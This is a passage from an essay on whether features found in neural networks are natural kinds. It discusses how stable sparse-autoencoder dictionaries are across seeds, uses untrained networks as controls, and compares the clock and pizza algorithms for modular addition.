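They then trained seven more autoencoders on Pythia, and about 35% of the entries in a typical dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every entry had the same independent 42% chance of turning up in each new run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight ($0.58^8 \approx 0.013$). Entries must therefore differ greatly in how often they reappear, with some turning up in almost every run and others in hardly any.

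The overlap fell when the dictionary was larger or when more entries could be active at once, and it rose with longer training. Autoencoders that penalize every strength above zero produced more overlap than the TopK type, which keeps the $k$ largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had reported that over 90% of entries recur, but they used the penalizing type and smaller dictionaries.

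An entry that appears in only one run can still be meaningful. Entries that recurred in more runs were easier to interpret on average, but one entry without a close counterpart responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a description of it accurately predicted when it would be active. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is one useful way of dividing up a model's activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

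Randomness in autoencoder training can even affect the dictionaries more than differences between models do. Lan and colleagues trained two autoencoders with different seeds on Pythia-70M, and the dictionaries for the same layer had an average SVCCA score of 0.376, while dictionaries from two different Gemma models had reached 0.70. Short training probably explains much of the low Pythia score, since those two autoencoders were trained on only about 100 million tokens.

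### Can better training fix it?

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reply that researchers should treat this inconsistency as a defect to repair. They measure consistency by

$$\frac{1}{m}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\bigl|\cos(d_i,\,d'_{\pi(i)})\bigr|$$

where $d_i$ and $d'_i$ are the entries of the two dictionaries and $\pi$ pairs them one to one. With suitable choices in design and training, TopK autoencoders on a language model scored 0.80. This figure is an average and doesn't mean that 80% of the entries recurred. If 60% matched perfectly and the rest had cosines of 0.5, the score would also be 0.80. We therefore can't set it directly against Paulo and Belrose's 30%.

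Song and colleagues also adapt a theorem that explains when only one dictionary is possible. Suppose that every activation vector is a sum of at most $k$ entries, and that no two different combinations of $k$ entries produce the same vector. Then there is a set of examples for which any two such dictionaries that rebuild every vector exactly must be the same, apart from the order and scale of their entries. The set contains

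$$k\binom{m}{k}^2$$

examples. Song and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with 16 true features, of which three were active at a time. The formula asks for 940,800 examples, but TopK autoencoders recovered the features almost perfectly from 50,000, with an average cosine of 0.97. The type that puts a price on strengths managed only 0.63. For a dictionary of 32,768 entries with 32 active at once, the formula gives a number with over 200 digits. Real dictionaries also fail to rebuild the activations exactly, so the theorem doesn't apply to them as it stands.

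Song and colleagues consider TopK more stable and blame the low figures on the older type, while Paulo and Belrose found TopK less stable on real models. An experiment in Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, suggests one reason for the disagreement. They made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, about 20 of which were active at once. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. When some were much rarer than others, as in real text, it recovered 43%, and three other recent designs recovered only 7–9%. TopK's advantage in an idealised test may therefore shrink on a real model.

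In that more realistic test, every design found the most common features and missed most of the rare ones. Two runs could find the same common features and miss the same rare ones, so making an autoencoder more consistent doesn't necessarily make its dictionary more complete.

### Dictionaries that start random and stay close to it

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers usually judge a dictionary by indirect tests. Korznikov and colleagues asked how well a partly random dictionary would do on these tests. They trained ordinary autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, along with versions whose decoder directions had to stay close to their random starting directions, with a cosine of at least 0.8.

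| Test | Ordinary dictionary | Dictionary held near its random start |
|---|---|---|
| Variation explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Recognising a concept from one entry | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing a fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

For the second test, a language model described each entry from texts that activated it, and another copy used the description to predict which other texts would activate it. Constrained entries had descriptions such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals". A sensible description is therefore weak evidence that training has found the right direction. Two entries in different models that can both be labelled "kindness" are also weaker evidence of a shared feature than they seem, especially if the same language model wrote both labels.

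For the third test, researchers search the whole dictionary for the entry that best separates, say, positive reviews from negative ones. Korznikov and colleagues point out that, with tens of thousands of entries, some will separate the two groups by chance, as in the example with 100 texts.

Calling these constrained dictionaries "random" is an exaggeration, however. Even an entry that starts perpendicular to the true feature can move until its cosine with that feature is 0.6, which is far closer than two random directions would normally be in a space with over 2,000 dimensions. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, the variation explained fell to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6. So learning does matter, even though heavily constrained dictionaries do almost as well as ordinary ones on the usual tests. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism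 of those tests, not of sparse autoencoders in general.

They also noticed that the directions in ordinary autoencoders tend to stay near their starting points while the error falls quickly. If this is typical, it would help explain Paulo and Belrose's result, because a different seed gives the entries different starting points and little in training would bring them together.

### What each design takes for granted

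An autoencoder can find a feature only in the form its design allows, usually a single direction. Sai Sumedh Hindupur and colleagues argued in 2025 that every design assumes concepts have a particular geometry and can miss those that don't.

For example, Lan and colleagues cite work that found features for the months of the year arranged in a circle in GPT-2, Mistral and Llama 3. Suppose the twelve months are evenly spaced around a circle and a dictionary has only three entries for them. One run might learn the directions of January, May and September, and represent the other months as mixtures of these. Another might learn March, July and November. By symmetry, both dictionaries describe the circle equally well and have the same total training loss. But each month in the second dictionary is 60 degrees from the nearest months in the first, which gives a cosine of 0.5, so by Paulo and Belrose's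 rule the two dictionaries would share no entries.

The model and the circle are the same in every run, and only the choice of three points on the circle is arbitrary. With twelve entries, each month could have its own and the disagreement would disappear. Partial recurrence across seeds can therefore result from the tool using the wrong units rather than from the model lacking a definite structure.

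Conversely, if two models arranged the months in different curves, an autoencoder with twelve entries might produce a "January" entry for both and not show the difference. Researchers could test whether a match depends on the autoencoder's design by using a different type on each model. Lan and colleagues did something close to this with two versions of Llama 3, because the available dictionaries were of different types. The SVCCA score was 0.3, after filters that kept only 7% of the pairs. This was comparable to the scores for late layers of the other models, so the comparison doesn't show how much the design mattered.

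### Are stable features better candidates for kinds?

The tool's randomness makes two dictionaries differ even if the models are the same, so it hides agreement and can't explain it. The tool's built-in assumptions may create agreement, because they are the same in every run. Rerunning the tool with new seeds measures the effect of randomness, but detecting the effect of the assumptions requires a different kind of tool.

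Failure to find a feature in a second model is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it. If two dictionaries trained on one model share 42% of their entries, we shouldn't expect dictionaries from two different models to share more, even if both models have the same features. Ognev and colleagues found that the best matches between separate dictionaries had a typical correlation of 0.45 across models and 0.77 across two seeds on a single model. The gap between 0.45 and 0.77, not the gap between 0.45 and 1, is a rough measure of how much the models themselves differ.

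A feature that recurs in several models, and in several autoencoder runs on each, is unlikely to be an accident of one autoencoder's starting weights. It may still depend on assumptions built into the autoencoder's design, the text all the models were trained on, or the labelers' habits. Stable features are therefore better candidates for natural kinds than unstable ones only to the extent that such accidents were a concern.

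Stability also favours frequently active entries over rare ones. Paulo and Belrose found that the most frequently active entries tended to recur in every run and the rarest in none, although some frequent entries had no counterparts either. But how often people write about something has little to do with whether it is a natural kind. Hafnium, a chemical element, is as good an example of a natural kind as philosophers have, but few texts mention it, so a "hafnium" entry might turn up in only one run out of nine. By contrast, the entry for adverbs such as "often" and "sometimes" had a counterpart in another run with a cosine similarity of 0.97.

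## Untrained networks as a control

Researchers can check how a tool's assumptions affect the results by trying a different kind of autoencoder or by applying the same tool to an untrained network. An untrained network has the usual layers and connections, but its weights are random. If it contains the same features as trained networks, or if untrained networks resemble each other as much as trained ones do, learning isn't needed to explain the result.

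The explanation may then be the network's design or the researchers' method. It may also be the inputs, because an untrained network still receives real pictures or text.

### Random language models with interpretable features

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. They compared each trained model with three random versions:

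- The first had the weights that the model started with before training.
- The second had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones in each part of the model. Training can change the overall size of the weights a lot, and this version preserves it.
- The third was like the second but kept the trained embeddings, which are the vectors that represent individual tokens when text enters the model.

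A further control used the trained model with noise as input. Each token got a new random vector every time it appeared, so the vector carried no information about which token it was.

For each autoencoder, they picked 100 dictionary entries at random. A language model described each entry, as in Korznikov and colleagues' test, and the description was then used to judge whether the words marked in a text were the ones that had activated the entry. In the largest Pythia model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while scores for the noise control were close to what guessing would produce. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models, which fits an earlier finding that such scores can be used to distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one.

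Most of the entries from random models responded to a single word, such as "small" or "papers", which is easy to describe. Some descriptions were also too abstract. One entry responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Tony Stark" and the company name "Stark Raving Solutions", but the language model described it as responding to nouns for people or bodies with authority over something.

Heap and colleagues therefore propose a rough measure of how abstract an entry is. If $p_t$ is the share of an entry's total activation that falls on token $t$ in its strongest examples, the entropy is

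$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

An entry that responds only to "small" has an entropy of 0, while one that responds equally to "wolf", "pack", "howl" and "den" has an entropy of 2. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models but stayed low in the random ones. High entropy alone doesn't distinguish the trained models, because the noise control had it too. The distinctive entries of the trained models responded to many different words and still had accurate descriptions.

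A short calculation shows why random layers can preserve features. Suppose that an activation vector is a sum of a few directions, $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and $z$ contains their strengths, most of them zero. A layer with random weights $W$ produces

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The features' directions have changed, but their strengths are the same, and few are above zero. An autoencoder can find the features again, even though the layer is untrained. The calculation leaves out the nonlinear parts of a real model.

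A "small" entry may appear in ten language models only because all ten received text containing the word "small". A recurring entry for economic development that responds to many different phrases would be better evidence that the models learned a shared feature.

### Random models that agree more than trained ones

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, applied the untrained control to similarity scores. They gave 14 language models 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness, and compared the models in pairs. The trained models had an average CKA of 0.612, while models with the same designs but random weights averaged 0.864. The neighbour score was also lower for trained models (0.435) than for random ones (0.592). Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity comes from architecture and that learning makes models less similar.

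Usama and Chang also divided the problems by how many models had solved them. Agreement was higher on problems that at most four of the 14 models solved than on those that at least ten solved. Huh and colleagues would instead expect models to agree most where they represent the world well. Usama and Chang suggest that models spread their attention over the whole text when a problem is hard, and that this averages out the differences between models. In mathematics, however, the models agreed more on the problems they solved.

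Finally, they looked for a decision point in each model, the first layer whose activations can be used to predict better than chance whether the model will answer correctly. Agreement was high before this point and low after it. The models seem to take in a problem in similar ways and then produce their answers differently.

The difficulty is that the score for trained models varies enormously between these analyses.

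| What was compared in trained models | Average CKA |
|---|---|
| Middle layers | 0.944 |
| Deep layers | 0.917 |
| Problems that few models solved | 0.897 |
| Layers before the decision point | 0.875 |
| Problems that most models solved | 0.830 |
| Comparison with random models | 0.612 |
| Layers after the decision point | 0.274 |

The random models' 0.864 falls in the middle of this list, so whether training reduces agreement depends on which layers one compares. Usama and Chang don't state which layers the 0.612 covers. It could be an average over the whole network. If 56% of the layers came before the decision point and 44% after it, the average would be $0.56 \times 0.875 + 0.44 \times 0.274$, or about 0.61. In that case, training would have reduced agreement only in the later layers, and agreement in the earlier layers would be about the same in trained and random models. But this doesn't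 explain how deep layers can score 0.917 when those after the decision point score 0.274.

The paper also reports the same neighbour score with five neighbours as with ten, both for hard problems and for easy ones, which would be an unlikely coincidence. In a test of four models without instruction training, the scores for the hardest and easiest problems differ by 0.135, but the paper gives the gap as 0.117. Using four kinds of problem may also inflate the scores. A random network could separate long arithmetic questions from short science questions just because they contain different words, and any two networks that did so would agree to some extent.

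None of this shows that the main result is wrong. The paper makes a good case that researchers should report an untrained baseline, but a single preprint with these gaps can't establish that training generally makes language models less alike. A better test would compare trained and untrained models layer by layer, within one kind of problem at a time.

### Face and number detectors without training

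Untrained image networks can contain surprisingly specific detectors. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) gave random weights to AlexNet, an early image network, and showed it faces, hands, horns, flowers, chairs and scrambled faces. Its last convolutional layer has 43,264 units, counting each filter at each position in the picture as a separate unit. On average, about 250 of them responded significantly more to faces than to the other pictures, compared with about 43 that would have passed the test by chance if no unit had any preference.

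The units also preferred faces in new sets of pictures, so the preference wasn't just a fluke of the original pictures. Scrambling the parts of a face removed the preference, even though the eyes and mouth were still there. A simple classifier could use the units to tell faces from other objects.

But Baek and colleagues also found units selective for other objects. The networks they studied in detail had 465 units that preferred faces and 772 that preferred horns. They found selective units for 39 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, mostly those with simple and distinctive shapes, such as the gazania flower. Among over 40,000 random combinations of simple patterns, a few will happen to fit a simple shape, so an exhaustive search for a "face unit" would find one in almost any network of this kind.

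Training can still change a feature that is already present in an untrained network. Selectivity for faces fell when the network was trained on ImageNet, which contains faces but has no category for them, and rose when the researchers added a face category. The network trained with that category had fewer face units than an untrained one but was better at detecting faces.

In 2021 Gwangsu Kim and colleagues reported that untrained networks also contain units that prefer a particular number of objects. *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* explains that a unit can get this preference by adding up the activity of other units, some of which rises with the number and some of which falls. For example, if one unit's activity for one to five dots is 0, 3, 4, 4, 4 and another's is 4, 4, 4, 3, 0, their sum is 4, 7, 8, 7, 4. A unit that adds them therefore prefers three dots without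 any training.

A later check in *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* also found number units in an untrained network. But most of them responded most strongly to the smallest or largest numbers, and their responses varied more than those of units in a trained network. Real neurons cover the numbers in between more evenly. The untrained network had a crude version of the feature, which a yes-or-no test for number units would have counted as a full match.

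### Do untrained networks resemble the brain?

Several studies, including one by Kazemian and colleagues in 2025, have reported that untrained convolutional networks match the visual cortex about as well as trained ones. If so, researchers can't take a network's resemblance to the brain as a sign that both have learned the same things about the world.

In *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026), the independent researcher Nils Leutenegger found that an untrained network, which recognised objects no better than chance, matched V1, the first visual area of the cortex, better than a trained copy that was 75% accurate. The advantage appeared when the pictures were 224 pixels wide but not when they were 32 pixels wide, the size used in training.

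In *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1*, Leutenegger (2026) later traced this result to how he had prepared the brain recordings. He had compared which pictures produced similar patterns of activity across V1. Pictures with strong contrast activate most of V1, so their patterns all look alike unless one first subtracts the average pattern. Without that step, the comparison mostly measures contrast, which happened to favour the untrained network.

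He tried 28 versions of the analysis on the original recordings from three people. The untrained network was clearly ahead in five, the trained one was clearly ahead in nine, and the rest were inconclusive. In recordings from eight other people, prepared in the standard way, no version favoured the untrained network. When he used each network's activations to predict the activity of each small region of V1, the trained network did better in both sets of recordings, but a simple description of each picture's brightness and contrast predicted V1 better than either network.

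He had also claimed that some learning methods modelled on the brain preserve the match to V1 better than standard training does. But in a correction to *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (2026), he reports that a software error had led him to process those networks differently, and that the central finding disappeared once he fixed it. He deserves credit for publishing these corrections, which also show how easily a comparison between trained and untrained networks can go wrong.

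In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) found a clearer benefit from training. They compared 20 trained image networks that differed only in their starting weights with 20 untrained networks that had the same starting weights. For each dimension of a network's activations, they tested how well the other networks predicted it, and how well brain scans of eight people looking at the same photographs did. Both groups had some dimensions that nearly all their members shared, but the trained networks' shared dimensions matched the brain much better. This fits an older result in *Correspondence of Deep Neural Networks and the Brain for Visual Textures* (2018), where random weights also fitted recordings from V2, the next visual area, less well than trained ones.

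Some agreement between image networks therefore arises without learning, but the part that best matches the brain appears only with learning. An average similarity score would mix the two.

### What the architecture contributes

A convolutional network applies the same filter everywhere, so it responds to a shape in much the same way wherever the shape appears. Most such networks also use pooling, which keeps only the strongest response in each small area. Suppose a filter's responses at four neighbouring positions are 0, 5, 0, 0. Pooling them in pairs gives 5, 0. If the shape moves one step left, the responses become 5, 0, 0, 0, and pooling still gives 5, 0. This holds for any filter weights. *When CNNs Meet Random RNNs* (2020) reports a finding by Saxe and colleagues that convolution and pooling also make networks with random weights sensitive to particular spacings of light and dark.

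Language models have a different built-in tendency. Each layer adds its output to its input instead of replacing it, so information about the original words can pass through many layers unchanged. This helps explain why Heap and colleagues found entries for single words deep inside random models.

These are clear examples of shared bias, but they count only partly against the realist. Engineers chose convolution because objects stay the same when they move, which is a fact about the world. Two untrained networks can both reflect that fact without having learned it, much as two cameras can produce similar pictures because both manufacturers understood optics. But this fact doesn't help identify natural kinds, because it is true of chairs as well as wolves.

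Chen and Bonner compared 19 networks with different architectures, including some that don't use convolution, all trained to classify ImageNet pictures. The networks had a small set of widely shared dimensions that matched the brain well. Convolution therefore can't be the whole reason trained image networks agree. Their training could also contribute, because all 19 learned the same categories from the same photographs.

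### Why random networks preserve distances

Random networks can agree because each preserves structure that was already in the inputs, so their agreement may still be evidence about the world.

Suppose a layer with $m$ neurons multiplies its input by random weights, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $1/m$. This multiplies the squared distance between two inputs by a random factor with mean 1 and standard deviation $\sqrt{2/m}$. Each neuron gives a very noisy estimate of the squared distance, but the errors largely cancel when there are many neurons.

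Suppose that a picture of a wolf has a squared distance of 2 from one picture and 4 from another.

| Neurons | Typical error | The 2 usually becomes | The 4 usually becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45% | 1.1–2.9 | 2.2–5.8 |
| 100 | 14% | 1.7–2.3 | 3.4–4.6 |
| 4,096 | 2% | 1.96–2.04 | 3.91–4.09 |

With ten neurons, the layer could easily reverse the order of the two distances, but with 4,096 it almost certainly won't.

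The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma extends this to a whole collection. For $n$ inputs, one can keep every squared distance within a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its original value if the number of neurons is at least

$$m = \frac{4\ln n}{\varepsilon^2/2 - \varepsilon^3/3}$$

For 1,024 pictures and an error of at most 20%, about 1,600 neurons are enough, however many pixels the pictures have. A million pictures would need only about 3,200. The lemma guarantees that suitable weights exist, and the usual proof finds them by drawing weights at random.

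Two wide random layers will usually represent pictures similarly because both approximately preserve the distances between the original pictures. Their individual neurons needn't match, since each computes a different random mixture of pixels. This would explain why Dravid and colleagues found few matching neurons in untrained networks even though Usama and Chang found high CKA.

Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, so the lemma doesn't apply to them directly. But *Randomness in Deconvolutional Networks for Visual Representation* (2017) gives a related result for a modified convolutional network with random weights. As the layers become infinitely wide, the network produces an image highly correlated with the original.

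The distances that a random network preserves reflect real properties of the pictures, but often the wrong ones for finding kinds. A picture of a wolf on snow may be closer in its pixels to a polar bear on snow than to a wolf on grass. A random network would preserve this similarity, along with any patterns that photographers' habits leave in the pixels.

This also means that lower agreement after training isn't necessarily evidence against realism. Two untrained networks that only rotate the original points have a CKA of 1, whereas networks A and B in the wolf and husky example had a CKA of only 0.47, although both had a feature that separated the animals perfectly. So even if Usama and Chang are right that training reduces CKA, trained networks may still share more features that track kinds than untrained networks do.

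### What each control rules out

Random weights remove the effects of training but leave the structure of the inputs intact. To remove that structure, researchers can shuffle the data, for example by putting the pixels of each picture in a random order. They have to use a different order for every picture. If they rearranged all the pictures in the same way, the distances between them wouldn't change at all. (Shuffling which captions go with which pictures, as Gröger and colleagues did, is a different control and measures the score expected by chance.)

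| Control | What is left | If the result survives, it doesn't require |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, real inputs | Architecture, inputs, method | Training |
| Training and testing on shuffled data | Architecture, optimiser, method | The structure that shuffling destroys |
| Random weights, shuffled inputs | Architecture, method | Either |

The second control can reveal agreement that the optimiser produces, as in Ziyin and Chuang's theorem, which an untrained network can't do because no optimiser has changed its weights. Its usefulness depends on what the shuffling destroys. Putting the words of a text in random order destroys the grammar but keeps the words, so a "small" entry would survive. Heap and colleagues' noise control destroyed more, but they applied it only to a model already trained on normal text.

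They also tried a small version of the third control, passing structureless random numbers through a small random network. An autoencoder could describe the output with almost as few active entries as when the input was built from a few features at a time. So part of what looks like a sparse set of features can come from the network's design and the autoencoder, without training or structure in the data.

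A feature that disappears under all three controls is probably learned from structure in the data, as the realist explanation requires. But the snow feature in the network that distinguished wolves from huskies would also pass this test, since neither an untrained network nor one trained on scrambled pictures would have linked snow to wolves.

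## Modular addition: one task, several algorithms

When a network learns from photographs, we can only guess which patterns in them it has learned. Some researchers therefore train small networks on arithmetic, where one known rule generates all the data and photographers' choices can't bias it. If separately trained networks ever learn the same features, they should do so here. Their features do overlap to some extent, but researchers disagree about how much, and part of the disagreement is about how to describe a network.

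### Adding on a clock

A meeting that starts at 10 and lasts three hours ends at 1. This is addition modulo 12, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 12. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses 59 instead of 12, which gives 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible sums. Researchers train a neural network on some of the sums and test it on the rest. The network scores every possible answer and outputs the one with the highest score.

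The network receives each number as a separate symbol, and nothing in the input marks 7 as closer to 8 than to 40. It has to learn a vector for each number. Many such networks first memorise the training sums and much later suddenly start to get new ones right, which researchers call grokking.

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out what one of these networks had learned. It had arranged the numbers in circles, and it added them by adding their angles. On one circle, the vector for the number $a$ is

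$$E_a = (\cos wa,\ \sin wa)$$

where $w$ is the angle between one number and the next. On an ordinary clock $w$ is 30°, so 10 lies at 300° and has the vector (0.5, −0.87), while 3 lies at 90° and has the vector (0, 1). Two identities from school trigonometry give the vector for the sum:

$$\cos(wa+wb) = \cos wa\,\cos wb - \sin wa\,\sin wb$$
$$\sin(wa+wb) = \sin wa\,\cos wb + \cos wa\,\sin wb$$

The first is 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87 and the second is −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The vector (0.87, 0.5) lies at 30°, the position of 1. Each candidate answer $c$ gets the score $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is 1 for the right answer, 0.87 for its neighbours 0 and 2, and −1 for 7, which is opposite 1 on the circle.

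This "clock" algorithm has to multiply parts of one vector by parts of the other. Ordinary layers do this poorly because they mostly add their inputs. Nanda's network was a transformer, the design behind language models, and its attention mechanism can do this multiplication.

### Slicing a pizza

Zhong and colleagues found that some networks do without the multiplication and simply average the two vectors. For 10 and 3 the average is (0.25, 0.07). In general it is

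$$\frac{E_a+E_b}{2} = \cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

The average of 10 and 3 points at 15°, half the angle of the right answer. The averages of all pairs with the same answer fall on one line through the centre, some on each side of it. Each answer therefore corresponds to two opposite slices of the disc, which is why Zhong and colleagues call this algorithm the "pizza".

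The network still has to double the angle and ignore which side the point is on. Taking absolute values does both, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. In the simplest version that Zhong and colleagues describe, 10 and 3 give the vector (0.18, 0.09), which points at about 27°. The nearest hour is 1, the correct answer.

The weakness is that the signal's strength depends on the factor $\cos(w(a-b)/2)$. The size of this factor is 0.97 for 6 and 7, which also add up to 1, but only 0.26 for 10 and 3, which lie nearly opposite each other. It is zero for numbers exactly opposite. The average of 1 and 7 and the average of 2 and 8 are both at the centre, so the network can't distinguish these sums, even though the answers are 8 and 10.

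With 59 numbers on a circle, no two are exactly opposite, but some come close. The networks make up for this by using several circles with different steps. If each hour lay 150° after the last instead of 30°, 10 and 3 would be next to each other, at 60° and 90°, and the signal would be 0.97 again. When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle from a pizza network, it got 32.8% of the sums right, compared with 91.4% when it had three circles.

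### How to tell a clock from a pizza

Both algorithms give the right answers, so Zhong and colleagues needed indirect tests to tell them apart. The pizza algorithm uses only the average of the two numbers' vectors, so a small change to either vector affects the scores in the same way. In the clock algorithm, the effect of changing one vector depends on the other, so the two effects can differ. The researchers measured a similarity of 99% between the two effects in a network with its attention held constant and 33% in one with ordinary attention.

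They also checked whether the score of the right answer depended on the distance between the two numbers, as it should in a pizza. It did in the first network and much less in the second. Finally, they kept one circle of the first network at a time and tried to predict its scores. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation and the clock formula about 75%. (Even the wrong formula does fairly well because the two differ only by the factor that weakens the signal.)

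They then trained many transformers, varying the strength of attention from none to full. Those with weak attention usually learned the pizza algorithm, and those with strong attention usually learned the clock. Wider networks needed stronger attention before they switched to the clock, probably because extra width helps the ordinary layers more. The algorithm changed with the architecture even though the task stayed the same, as the shared-bias explanation predicts.

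However, these results cover only a minority of the networks. About 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged their numbers in nearly perfect circles, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The cutoff was strict, so some of the others may have had slightly irregular circles. But some had lines or three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

### Is the clock really a pizza?

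Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, deny that the clock and the pizza are different algorithms. They grouped first-layer neurons by frequency (the number of times a neuron's activity rises and falls as an input goes from 0 to 58) and examined the shape formed by each group's activations across all 3,481 sums. In both clock and pizza networks, the shape was a flat disc, with two directions accounting for over 99% of the variation. They found the same shape in a clock network and a pizza network downloaded from Zhong and colleagues. They conclude that pure clocks are possible but don't arise in practice.

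They also trained networks that place the two numbers' vectors side by side instead of adding them. These networks formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which needs four directions. When they compared where neurons responded most strongly, the clock and pizza designs differed by 0.02 to 0.03, while the side-by-side design differed from the rest by 0.17 to 0.29.

This is good evidence that clocks and pizzas have a lot in common, but calling them "the same" is too strong. The small difference was statistically significant. The two designs differed by 0.78 on the symmetry test that Zhong and colleagues devised. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues label this a very strong difference, although they also write that the designs are very close under all metrics. A few neurons in the networks with full attention responded to the sum of the two numbers, as a clock requires.

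They account for the torus by noting that adding its coordinates in pairs flattens it into the disc. They suggest that universality may mean that networks learn either one universal shape or a linear projection of it. But this standard is too easy to meet. In a network without attention, everything that enters the first layer's neurons is a linear projection of the raw input, whatever the network has learned, so any two such networks would count as sharing something. The fact that the projections form circles is more informative, because they could have formed other shapes.

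### Shuffling five cards

Addition modulo 59 is an example of a group, a collection of operations that one can combine and undo. The 120 ways of rearranging five cards form another, because two rearrangements in a row always amount to a third. Unlike in addition, the order matters. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) describes a typical experiment, in which a network learns from 40% of the 14,400 possible pairs of rearrangements and has to predict the results of the rest. The paper adds that the test pairs are new combinations of rearrangements the network has already seen, so the network can succeed only by learning the rule.

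Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the clock algorithm to all finite groups. Each member of a group can be assigned a matrix so that multiplying two members' matrices gives the matrix for their combination. Mathematicians call such an assignment a representation, which is a different sense of the word from the one used for networks. For addition on a clock, the matrices are rotations. For rearrangements of five cards, one representation assigns 1 to rearrangements that take an even number of swaps and −1 to those that take an odd number. Another uses 4 × 4 matrices.

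Suppose $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$ are the matrices for two rearrangements. The network multiplies them and scores each candidate $c$ by

$$\operatorname{tr}\bigl(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\bigr)$$

where tr is the sum of the numbers on the diagonal. This sum is largest when $c$ undoes nothing more and nothing less than the combination of $a$ and $b$, that is, when $c$ is the right answer. In their main network, the two representations I have described explained 84.8% of the variation in the scores. Discarding everything else made the network's test error 70% smaller.

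Chughtai and colleagues found this algorithm across several groups and architectures. But the seed affected which representations a network used, how many it used, and the order in which it learned them. They therefore distinguish strong universality, where similar training always produces the same features, from weak universality, where the features come from a common family but each network's selection is somewhat arbitrary. They found evidence for the weak version and against the strong one.

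This is the closest anyone has come to the "periodic table" of features Olah and colleagues imagined. For five cards, mathematicians can list all the basic representations in advance, and there are six apart from a trivial one. The structure of the task determines the list, as the realist would hope, but which entries a particular network uses depends on chance.

### Two readings of the same network

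Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated this experiment with five cards and found what they considered a different algorithm. Almost every neuron took only a few distinct values, which depended on simple facts about the rearrangement, such as where one particular card went.

One example is a neuron that helps determine whether two successive rearrangements move the card in position 5 to position 1. It assigns the first rearrangement a number based on where that card goes, and the second a number based on which position's card it moves to position 1.

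| Position in between | Number for the first rearrangement | Number for the second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 4 |
| 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | −2 |
| 5 | 4 | −4 |

If the first rearrangement moves the card from 5 to 2, and the second moves the card in 2 to 1, the numbers cancel. If the second instead moves the card in 4 to 1, the total is −4. The neuron turns negative totals into zero, so the network needs a second neuron with all the signs reversed. When both neurons output zero, the card has gone from 5 to 1. There are 25 such pairs of start and finish positions, and together they identify the whole rearrangement. The set of all rearrangements that move a given card to a given place is called a coset.

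Stander and colleagues write that Chughtai and colleagues had studied "the exact same model and setting" and reached completely different conclusions. In 2024 Wilson Wu and colleagues set out to unify the two accounts.

The two accounts overlap more than this suggests. We can write any rearrangement as a 5 × 5 grid, with a 1 in row $i$ and column $j$ if the card in position $j$ moves to position $i$, and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying two grids gives the grid for the combined rearrangement, so the grids are a representation in Chughtai's sense. If we remove the part that is the same for every rearrangement, the rest is equivalent to the 4 × 4 matrices. The grid's 25 entries are also exactly the facts that the neurons in Stander's account detect. A network that stores either the matrices or these facts therefore stores both, and the two groups disagree mainly about how the network computes the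 answer from the inputs.

Both groups tested their accounts by intervening on the network, and both concluded that their own was right. The analysts' choices hid what the networks had in common, rather than creating a false appearance of similarity. If careful researchers can describe the same kind of network so differently, then reports of different algorithms from two groups are weak evidence that their networks differ.

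### Looking for a more general algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks and pizzas are two ways of carrying out the same, more abstract algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which breaks a large sum into smaller ones. For example, we can work out 10 + 3 on a 12-hour clock from the remainders after dividing by 3 and by 4, because 12 is 3 × 4. Dividing the sum by 3 leaves 1, so the answer must be 1, 4, 7 or 10. Dividing it by 4 also leaves 1, so the answer must be 1, 5 or 9. The answer is therefore 1, the only number on both lists.

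The number 59 is prime, so it has no such factors, but according to McCracken and colleagues, the networks do something similar with approximate lists. A neuron with a given frequency is active for numbers near one another on its circle, which gives a rough list of possible answers. Neurons with other frequencies give different lists, and only the right answer fits all of them well.

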